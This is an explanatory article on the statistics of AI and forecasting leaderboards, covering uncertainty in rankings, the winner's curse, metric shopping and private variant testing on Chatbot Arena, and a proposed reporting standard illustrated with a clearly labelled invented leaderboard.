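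A lead can look real when the calculation treats every question as independent and still be luck once it accounts for questions that share a passage. Miller found that, for single models' scores, this correction tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but raised it by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

Organisers also have to decide what counts as a source of uncertainty. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) compares 15 models on MMLU, using 100 questions from each subject and 100 wordings of the instructions. It analyses the same gaps between models in three ways.

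| What counts as one observation | Observations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each question with each wording | 570,000 | Models clearly separated |
| Each wording, averaged over all questions | 100 | Models clearly separated |
| Each subject, averaged over questions and wordings | 57 | Many models overlap |

The models overlap in the last row because their relative strengths differ much more between subjects than between wordings. Having fewer observations doesn't explain the overlap, since the models stayed separated when Neuhof and Benjamini used only 57 wordings. A claim that one model will do better on knowledge tests in general needs the last row, while the first row is enough to claim that it did better on these exact questions.

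Comparing more pairs of models also raises the chance that at least one pair will appear to differ by luck. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs at the usual 5% level. In 19% of the simulations, at least one pair falsely appeared to differ.

The Holm correction limits the chance of finding false differences when many pairs of systems are compared. It sorts the p-values, requires the smallest to be below 0.05 divided by the number of pairs, then divides by one fewer for the next, and stops at the first failure. When Mandujano Reyes compared six models on 1,497 exam questions, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before the correction and 3 after it. One of those three was borderline under another valid method, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a limit of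 0.0033. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) resamples whole clusters and corrects for every pair, including those the user might not report.

### The smallest detectable gap

Leaderboard organisers can publish the smallest gap between systems that their benchmark can reliably detect. Sikder and Pillutla call this the board's resolution and define it as the smallest true difference that a test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time. It describes the benchmark as a whole, whereas an interval describes one comparison after the results are in.

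For GIFT-Eval, with 28 independent datasets, this is about three standard errors. The observed gap has to exceed roughly 2.1 standard errors to count as a difference, and the true gap has to be about 0.9 larger still for that to happen four times in five. The systems in fourth and fifth place were 0.91 rank places apart, and the standard error of that gap was 2.24:

Smallest detectable gap ≈ 3.0 × 2.24 = 6.7 rank places

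Across the nine neighbouring pairs in the top ten, the smallest detectable gap had a median of 6.8 places, while the actual gap had a median of 0.91. The whole top ten spanned 11 places. The leader was 4.25 places ahead of the runner-up, but the interval for that lead ran from −2.4 to 10.9, which includes zero.

Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of datasets, so detecting the gap between fourth and fifth place would take about (2.8 × 2.24 / 0.91)² ≈ 48 times as many datasets, or more than 1,300. (The multiplier falls from 3.0 to 2.8 when there are many datasets.) This assumes the new datasets would vary as much as the current ones, but data from another leaderboard suggest they would vary more, which would raise the number.

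Sikder and Pillutla repeated the calculation on five more leaderboards. The third column below divides the detectable gap by the typical gap between neighbours, so a value above 1 means the typical gap is too small to detect reliably. The last column counts separated pairs before any correction for multiple comparisons.

| Leaderboard | Independent sources | Detectable gap / typical gap | Neighbouring pairs separated |
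|---|---|---|---|
| GIFT-Eval | 28 | 7.5 | 1 of 9 |
| fev-bench | 39 | 3.6 | 0 of 9 |
| fev-bench-mini | 15 | 7.0 | 1 of 9 |
| Chronos Benchmark II | 19 | 19 | 0 of 9 |
| TIME | 39 | 11 | 0 of 9 |
| BOOM, by series | 2,554 | 0.63 | 9 of 9 |
| BOOM, by domain | 23 | 2.04 | 5 of 9 |

BOOM is the only one of the six that can separate its whole top ten, and only if its 2,554 series are independent. If the same models tend to do well on series from the same domain, the second BOOM row is more accurate, and BOOM cannot separate four of the nine neighbouring pairs.

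The choice of test also matters. In simulations of a leaderboard with GIFT-Eval's layout and no true differences, a test that allowed for clusters gave false alarms 4.4% to 6.8% of the time. A bootstrap that resampled the 97 configurations as if they were independent did so 10% to 35% of the time whenever configurations from the same dataset were correlated.

A leaderboard's detectable gap can also change as new systems are added. By 13 November 2026, GIFT-Eval had grown from 128 displayed entries to 170. Its detectable gap had risen to 17.3 places, while neighbouring systems were only 0.48 places apart. Many of the new entries probably had similar scores, so a small change in a system's error now moves it past more of the other systems. This makes gaps measured in rank places hard to compare between dates.

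### Tiers and rank intervals

When the data can't show which of two adjacent systems is better, the organisers can display tiers instead of a strict order. In Sikder and Pillutla's version, the top tier contains the leader and every system the test can't distinguish from it.

The size of the leading tier depends on the scoring rule. It had 3 entries under mean rank, the rule GIFT-Eval displays, and 17 under the geometric mean, which doesn't depend on the other entries. The clustered test often gives false alarms with the geometric mean, but a more reliable test still put 16 entries in the tier.

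The top ten entries were all pipelines that select or combine several forecasting models, and nine of them declared no code for reproducing the result. The 17-entry tier also included TimesFM-3, a single model that anyone can download. For a user who has to run the system, a statistical tie with the leader may be reason enough to choose TimesFM-3.

A tier boundary doesn't always mark a detectable difference. Suppose three systems score 80, 77 and 74, and only gaps of 5 or more are detectable. The leading tier includes the systems at 80 and 77 but not the one at 74, even though the gap between 77 and 74 is also too small to detect.

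Rank intervals avoid hard boundaries by giving each system its own range of plausible places. To build them, Neuhof and Benjamini test every pair and count the clear results:

Best plausible place = 1 + number of systems that are clearly better

Worst plausible place = number of systems − number that are clearly worse

If two of ten systems are clearly better than system A and three are clearly worse, A's interval runs from third to seventh place. The test can also ignore gaps smaller than a set margin, such as two percentage points, even if they are statistically clear.

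Intervals built by resampling alone can be unreliable when systems are tied, which is when readers most need a reliable interval. In simulations in Neuhof and Benjamini's *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026), bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time when no systems were tied but only 66% of the time when some were. Intervals from pairwise tests contained them at least 98% of the time in both cases.

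The same paper extends the idea to a task no system has yet faced by taking the intervals from each existing task and cutting off the extremes. Neuhof and Benjamini tried this on TabArena, which compares 44 methods for predicting from tabular data across 51 datasets. The method guarantees coverage only if the new task resembles the old ones. Even then, with the settings they used for their charts, it guarantees only 45% coverage, so a system's rank on a new dataset could easily fall outside its interval.

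### The winner's curse

The top score on a leaderboard is usually too high, even if nobody has cheated, because a system that finishes first among several close rivals has probably benefited from luck as well as ability.

Suppose five systems would each solve 70% of all possible tasks, and a benchmark tests them on 100. Each score has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 4.6 percentage points. If the scores vary independently, the top score will average about 75%, which overstates the winner's ability by about 5 points. With 20 equal systems, the top score will average almost 79%. With five systems and 400 tasks, it will average under 73%, since four times as many tasks halve the standard deviation. The effect is usually smaller on real benchmarks, because systems tend to fail on the same tasks, which makes their scores vary together.

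Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate the excess from the leaderboard's own data. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, the method works as follows:

1. Draw 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and rank all the systems on them.
2. Take the winner of this draw and subtract its score on the full benchmark from its score in the draw.
3. Repeat 5,000 times and average the differences.
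4. Multiply by √(268/500) = 0.73, because luck plays a smaller part in a larger sample.

Each draw represents a new leaderboard, and the full benchmark represents the truth. The draws are smaller than the benchmark because full-size draws would tend to repeat the order that tied systems got by chance.

In a snapshot with 173 entries, two systems shared first place with 79.2%. The method lowered their score by 0.9 points to 78.3% and the third system's from 78.8% to 78.2%, which reduced the lead from 0.4 points to 0.1. The top score had risen 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Some of the announced records may therefore have been luck, though the 0.9-point correction applies to the 2026 leaders and could be different for each earlier record.

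Xu and colleagues also use the draws to group systems into tiers. They find the range of places that covers at least 80% of each system's draws, then group systems whose ranges overlap. Thirteen of the 173 entries fell into the top tier. The top tier held several models on 12 of 14 benchmarks, and the correction to the top score exceeded one percentage point on 7. The largest correction, 3.9 points, was on the instruction-following part of LiveBench, which has only 50 tasks. On that part, 19 of the 81 models shared the top tier.

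These tiers depend on a threshold that the organisers choose. If the range has to cover 95% of the draws instead of 80%, the top tier on SWE-bench Verified grows from 13 entries to 24.

To check the correction, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks in half at random, picked the winner on one half and rescored it on the other. Averaged over the 14 benchmarks, the winner's score was off by 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after. In simulations with known true scores, the average overestimate fell from 1.41 to 0.21 points.

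The correction accounts only for chance in which tasks the benchmark includes. It doesn't account for a model giving different answers when rerun, which the paired runs of trading agents showed can be a large effect. It also can't remove the advantage a developer gains by training on the benchmark's tasks, or by testing many versions privately and submitting only the best.

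## Preventing metric shopping: what to fix in advance and what to report

A developer who tests many versions of a system and submits only the best one gets a score that is partly luck. Trying many metrics, periods or aggregation rules and reporting the best result has the same effect, and takes less work because nobody has to rerun the system.

### How quickly a false win appears

Suppose two systems are equally good, so each has a 50% chance of leading on any one metric. If the metrics are independent:

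Chance that a given system leads on at least one of *m* metrics = 1 − 0.5^*m*

If two systems are equally likely to lead on each of five independent metrics, a given system has a 1 − 1/32 = 97% chance of leading on at least one. There is a 94% chance that each system leads on at least one, so both developers could truthfully advertise a win.

Asking for statistical significance slows this down but doesn't stop it. When two systems are equal, a test at the 5% level wrongly reports a difference one time in 20:

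Chance of at least one false difference in *m* independent tests = 1 − 0.95^*m*

| Independent metrics tried | Chance that a given system leads on at least one | Chance that at least one test reports a false difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 5 | 97% | 23% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 40% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 64% |

Real metrics are correlated, which lowers these figures. If the gaps on five metrics are normally distributed and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the chance of leading on at least one falls from 97% to 83%.

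### Eight winners from one study

Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, measured how far such choices could move a real ranking. They took an existing comparison of 13 methods for predicting how long cancer patients survive, which used 18 datasets, and ranked the methods again under every combination of four choices:

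- the datasets: all 18, or one of eight subsets of 8 to 10, such as those with the most patients
- the metric: a version of the Brier score, or an index of how well a method orders patients by risk
- the rule for runs that failed: four options
- the aggregation rule: mean, median, mean rank or number of first places

This gave 9 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 288 rankings. Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one, and four more came second. Even a baseline that ignored all information about individual patients reached third place.

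Few researchers would try 288 combinations, so Nießl and colleagues also simulated a researcher who makes one choice at a time and keeps whichever option most helps a favoured method. Eight of the 13 methods reached their best rank from the 288 combinations, and three more came within one place of it. Eleven of the 13 needed no more than two changes from the original study's choices. A researcher could make two such changes in good faith, with a plausible reason for each.

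The metric and the datasets affected the ranking most, and the rule for failed runs least. Some of the changes in ranking are probably noise, because the subsets had half as many datasets as the original study. The choices also couldn't produce every result. For example, a reference method called Clinical Only came first or second in about half of the rankings and never last. The evidence comes from one study in one field, and methods that differ more in quality would change places less.

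### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

On the leaderboard Chatbot Arena, visitors type a request and vote for the better of two answers from unnamed language models. The operators convert the votes into ratings with a Bradley–Terry model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that some companies tested several unreleased models there at once and published only the score of the model they released. The researchers found 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4. They found 10 from Google and none from academic labs. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

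Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model to see how far apart their scores could be by chance alone. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap between their scores was ordinary noise. This is true, but a company can exploit that noise if it is allowed to publish the higher of two scores.

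The two sides also disagreed about how much private testing helps. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain, but their paper is inconsistent, giving about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 for 20 variants in another. Arena objected that these figures depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the scores vary, and estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

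A rough calculation gives a figure between these estimates. The lower-scoring copy's margin of about 21 points either way implies a standard error of about 10.7. If a company tested 27 equally good variants with that precision, the best score would be about 21 points too high on average, which is more than the 17-point gap that contained four models.

Arena also argued that the excess disappears as new votes arrive. If Arena pools old and new votes, the excess halves once a model has as many new votes as old ones. A rating that used only votes cast after the release would avoid the problem from the start.

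Even without luck, a company that tests many variants can release the one that Arena's voters like best. Arena considers this useful because it helps companies find their best models. It said any company could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for xAI or OpenAI.

Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena permanently publish the score of every variant and set a public limit, such as three private variants at a time. Arena agreed to neither and kept publishing scores only for publicly available models, but it announced that it would state its rules for testing several variants and mark retired models. It also planned to label a score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes after release, if more than ten models had been tested privately in parallel. Under that plan, a company could still test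 ten variants and publish one score without that label.

Arena said it was working with the researchers to amend their claims. The version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* for the machine learning conference NeurIPS 2025 kept the finding that one company had tested 27 private variants.

### Contests that reward exaggeration

Contests can distort forecasts even when they use a proper scoring rule. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2007 model by Lichtendahl and Winkler in which two forecasters care about both their scores and beating each other. The forecasters typically do best by reporting more extreme probabilities than they believe.

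Suppose Ana believes an event has an 80% chance and knows her only rival will say 90%. If she says 80%, she has the better Brier score only if the event doesn't happen, so she expects to win 20% of the time. If she says 95%, she wins whenever the event happens, which she expects 80% of the time. Her expected Brier score worsens from 0.160 to 0.183, but this doesn't matter to her if only the winner gets a prize.

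Some contestants do this deliberately. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to forecast US college basketball games, said he had modelled the other contestants' likely submissions as well as the games. He then searched for the forecasts most likely to finish in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can always give forecasters a strict reason to be honest. A forecaster can report infinitely many probabilities, but the rule has only a few possible results, so some dishonest reports must do just as well as the honest one. Their solution is a lottery with better odds for better scores, as Sempere and Lawsen also suggested. With two forecasters and one question, the Brier score version is:

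Chance of winning = 1/2 + (rival's Brier score − own Brier score) / 2

Ana can change only her own Brier score, so she maximises her chance of winning by minimising that score's expected value, which she does by reporting what she believes. By her own estimate, she has a 50.5% chance of winning if she says 80% and a 49.4% chance if she says 95%.

The main drawback is that these odds are close to a coin toss. For contests with many questions, Witkowski and colleagues propose holding one lottery per question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If what forecasters learn about one question doesn't change their beliefs about the others, this method keeps the incentive for honesty and, with enough questions, almost always picks the best forecaster.

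However, that number can be very large. If one of two forecasters has an average Brier score 0.02 better than the other's, that forecaster wins each lottery 51% of the time and needs about 6,800 independent questions to have a 95% chance of winning most of the lotteries. If the two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by 0.2, MacKay's rule implies that averaging their Brier scores would identify the better one equally reliably after about 270 questions. Organisers who mainly want to find the best forecaster may therefore prefer to use ordinary scores and drop the prize for first place.

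Ordinary scores often don't rank the best forecaster first, even when everyone is honest. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2021) simulated a tournament with 300 forecasters and 100 questions. The forecasters' typical errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate forecaster, and the few most accurate ones never won.

The most accurate forecasters gave nearly the same forecasts, so they got nearly the same score. Less accurate forecasters made varied errors, and there were so many of them that a few happened to make errors that matched the outcomes. When Aldous made every forecaster less accurate, with errors from 15 to 45 points, better forecasters won more often, but the winner was still less likely to be one of the very best than most people would expect.

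The simulation assumes that forecasters make independent errors, while real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong together. Aldous also notes that the superforecasters stayed accurate for years after their selection, which a lucky group would not have done. Repeatedly finishing near the top is therefore much better evidence of skill than winning once.

### A reporting standard

No single rule prevents every kind of selection. The following nine items each address a specific abuse.

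| What the organisers publish | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| 1. One primary metric and evaluation period, named before any outcome is known | Picking the metric or dates that favour a system |
| 2. Every forecast, with a public time stamp | Changing or adding forecasts after the event |
| 3. The scoring code and each system's score on each question | Claims that nobody can check or rescore |
| 4. A rule for missing answers | Raising an average by skipping hard questions |
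| 5. Results under a short list of alternatives, also named in advance | Presenting a fragile win as a solid one |
| 6. The number of variants each developer tried | Submitting the luckiest of many versions |
| 7. Intervals and tiers | Advertising a gap that could be noise |
| 8. The score of a plain baseline | Presenting an easy result as skill |
| 9. A dated notice of any change of metric, with old and new scores side by side | Switching to a metric that favours a system without telling readers |

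Entrants can time-stamp a forecast without revealing it to their rivals. They run the forecast file through a program that produces a short code, or fingerprint, and post the code before the deadline. Changing even one number in the file would change the code, so anyone can later check that the published file is the original.

A time stamp doesn't help if entrants can register many files and reveal only one. For ten yes/no questions, a developer could register all 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and one would be perfect. Organisers should accept one file per entrant or publish every file registered.

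The number of variants is the hardest item to verify. Organisers can count the submissions to their own leaderboard, but they have to rely on developers to report private tests. Using new questions for the final ranking reduces the problem, since luck on the old questions doesn't carry over.

### An invented example

PortCast is an imaginary leaderboard that asks AI systems whether cargo traffic at various ports will rise. On 1 December 2025, its organisers publish this notice:

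- The primary metric is the average Brier score on 600 questions that open between 1 January and 30 June 2026. Each system gives one forecast per question, on the opening day.
- Entrants post a fingerprint of each file before the deadline. After the questions resolve, the organisers publish the forecasts, the scoring code and the score for every question.
- A missing forecast counts as 50%, and the table lists only systems that answered at least 95% of the questions.
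- The alternatives are log loss with forecasts capped at 1% and 99%, the Brier score with every port weighted equally, and the Brier score for April to June only.
- The baseline always forecasts the previous year's rate of increases at that port.

The organisers publish these results in July, with lower scores better:

| | Brier score (primary) | Log loss | Ports weighted equally | April to June | Questions answered | Variants tried |
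|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.148 | 0.455 | 0.152 | 0.146 | 99% | 14 |
| System B | 0.151 | 0.452 | 0.150 | 0.152 | 100% | 1 |
| System C | 0.153 | 0.468 | 0.156 | 0.153 | 97% | 3 |
| Baseline | 0.176 | 0.530 | 0.177 | 0.174 | 100% | 1 |

With questions clustered by port, the standard error of the gap between any two entries is 0.0035, so the interval for A's lead over B is −0.004 to 0.010. The smallest detectable gap is about 0.010, so A, B and C share the top tier. All three clearly beat the baseline.

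A's developer says it chose among its 14 variants using questions from 2025. If it had used the 2026 questions, the result would be suspect. With 14 equally good variants and a standard error of 0.0025 for each score, the top-scoring one would look about 0.004 better than it was, which is more than A's lead over B.

The organisers also announce that the primary metric will weight ports equally for questions that open after 1 August, because a few large ports supplied half the questions. Under the new metric, B would have led A by 0.002. They publish both columns until the end of the year and keep A first in the January to June table.

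### How current practice compares

*Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 18 studies of AI trading agents for six kinds of information that readers need to judge a reported return. The table leaves out studies to which a question didn't apply.

| Information | Full | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the agent received each input and when its trades filled | 0 | 14 | 0 |
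| Whether the model could have memorised the test period | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| How and when the researchers chose the assets | 0 | 11 | 3 |
| Trading costs | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| How they chose the final setup, and how much repeated runs varied | 0 | 15 | 1 |
| Separate results for different market periods | 6 | 6 | 2 |

The last row is uncertain because, according to the review's text, four studies give full information on market periods. No study in the other rows gives a complete account.

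Xu and colleagues found no study that corrected its results for the number of setups tried. FinMem, for example, selected the risk setting that earned its agent the most during the test period. It also ran the agent five times, but repeated runs measure how much the results vary and don't correct for choosing the setting on the test data.

In the review's example of how to count variants, four prompts and three memory settings make 12 setups, and five runs of each make 60 results. Picking the setup with the best average means choosing among 12 options, while reporting the best single run means choosing among 60.

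Xu and colleagues selected the 18 studies by judgment, so the counts don't show how common these gaps are in the field. They also refined their criteria during the review without registering them in advance. Their labels describe only what each paper reported, so a poorly documented trading result may still be sound.

Time-series leaderboards do better on some items. The six that Sikder and Pillutla analysed publish each system's score on each task, which is why outsiders could rescore them. Five others publish no such file. Even the six don't record how each developer ran its model, so Sikder and Pillutla propose that every entry report five more details:

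- how much history the model actually received
- how the developer combined the scores
- how many test windows it used and how far apart they were
- whether it rescaled the data first
- how many forecasts it sampled and how it summarised them

The evaluation software sets three of these, so a leaderboard could collect them automatically. The list doesn't include the number of variants tried.

Scores for each task let readers check whether a change of metric alters the ranking. GIFT-Eval ranked systems by their mean rank on CRPS until 5 August 2025, then switched to mean rank on a scaled error computed from a single predicted value. Sikder and Pillutla applied both rules to the same task scores from September 2026 and found the same three systems in the leading tier under each.

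Another leaderboard, TS-Arena, meets the standard on time stamps because it collects forecasts before the outcomes exist. Developers therefore can't change their forecasts afterwards or train on the answers. TS-Arena also publishes intervals for its ratings. However, it doesn't meet the standard on scoring code, because outsiders can't reproduce its ranking without the unpublished formula that updates the ratings.

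Official guidance now covers several of the nine items. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Its glossary calls preregistration (agreeing on the method before collecting data) best practice for AI evaluations. Evaluators should write and approve their planned experiments and a draft report before they get access to the model.

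Under the guidance, evaluators should also document the metric and aggregation method, report uncertainty, and record every setting they tried, including discarded ones. They should adjust prompts and settings on one part of the data and report results on another. The suggested starting split is 70–80% of the questions for adjustments and 20–30% for the final result.

This split makes rankings less certain. On a benchmark with 500 questions, 20% leaves only 100 for the final result, which more than doubles the standard error of a model's score compared with using all 500. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and an evaluator comparing two similar models should probably keep more questions for the final test.

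The guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it gives no advice on tiers. It is also aimed at independent evaluators, but most metric shopping probably happens when developers announce their own results.

The US standards agency NIST published draft voluntary guidelines for benchmark evaluations in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. A companion NIST report describes statistical models, tested on 22 language models, that often measure the uncertainty in benchmark scores more precisely than current methods.

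### Objections to fixing the metric

The standard allows organisers to change a primary metric they named in advance, provided they publish a dated notice. Otherwise, organisers who later found that the metric was a poor choice would have to keep publishing a misleading ranking. Nießl and colleagues also accept replacing a metric if researchers justify and document the change. ForecastBench's organisers, for instance, explained their switch to the Brier Index.

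A late change of metric can still be self-serving, even when the stated reason is good. Applying the new metric only to future questions removes most of the temptation, because nobody yet knows which system it will favour. PortCast's organisers knew that equal weights would have helped B in the past, but A's developer had time to adapt before the new period began.

A more serious objection is that fixing a metric encourages developers to train for it. Singh and colleagues tested this by varying how much of a model's training data came from Chatbot Arena. When they raised the share from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate against another model on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model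 would gain with real voters. The experiment still shows that training for one test can raise a model's score on it without improving the model much in general.

Keeping the metric secret would discourage this, but it would also let the organisers choose it after seeing the results. A better solution is to publish the metric and hide the questions. In July, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported on NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, which scores models on data that their developers haven't seen. Live forecasting questions have the same advantage. A developer who trains a model to get a good Brier score on future events has to make it forecast better, although it may improve only on the kinds of question on the leaderboard.

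The standard also requires organisers to publish more numbers, which gives everyone more to pick from. B's developer could truthfully announce that its system "leads PortCast on log loss". But PortCast's organisers named the primary metric seven months earlier, and their table shows B behind A on that metric and in the same tier. A journalist can check the claim in a minute, but couldn't if the developer had run its own comparison and published only the log loss.

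Many readers won't check, so the organisers should also write the sentence they want people to quote. For PortCast, it could be "Systems A, B and C are statistically tied for first place, and all three beat the baseline."
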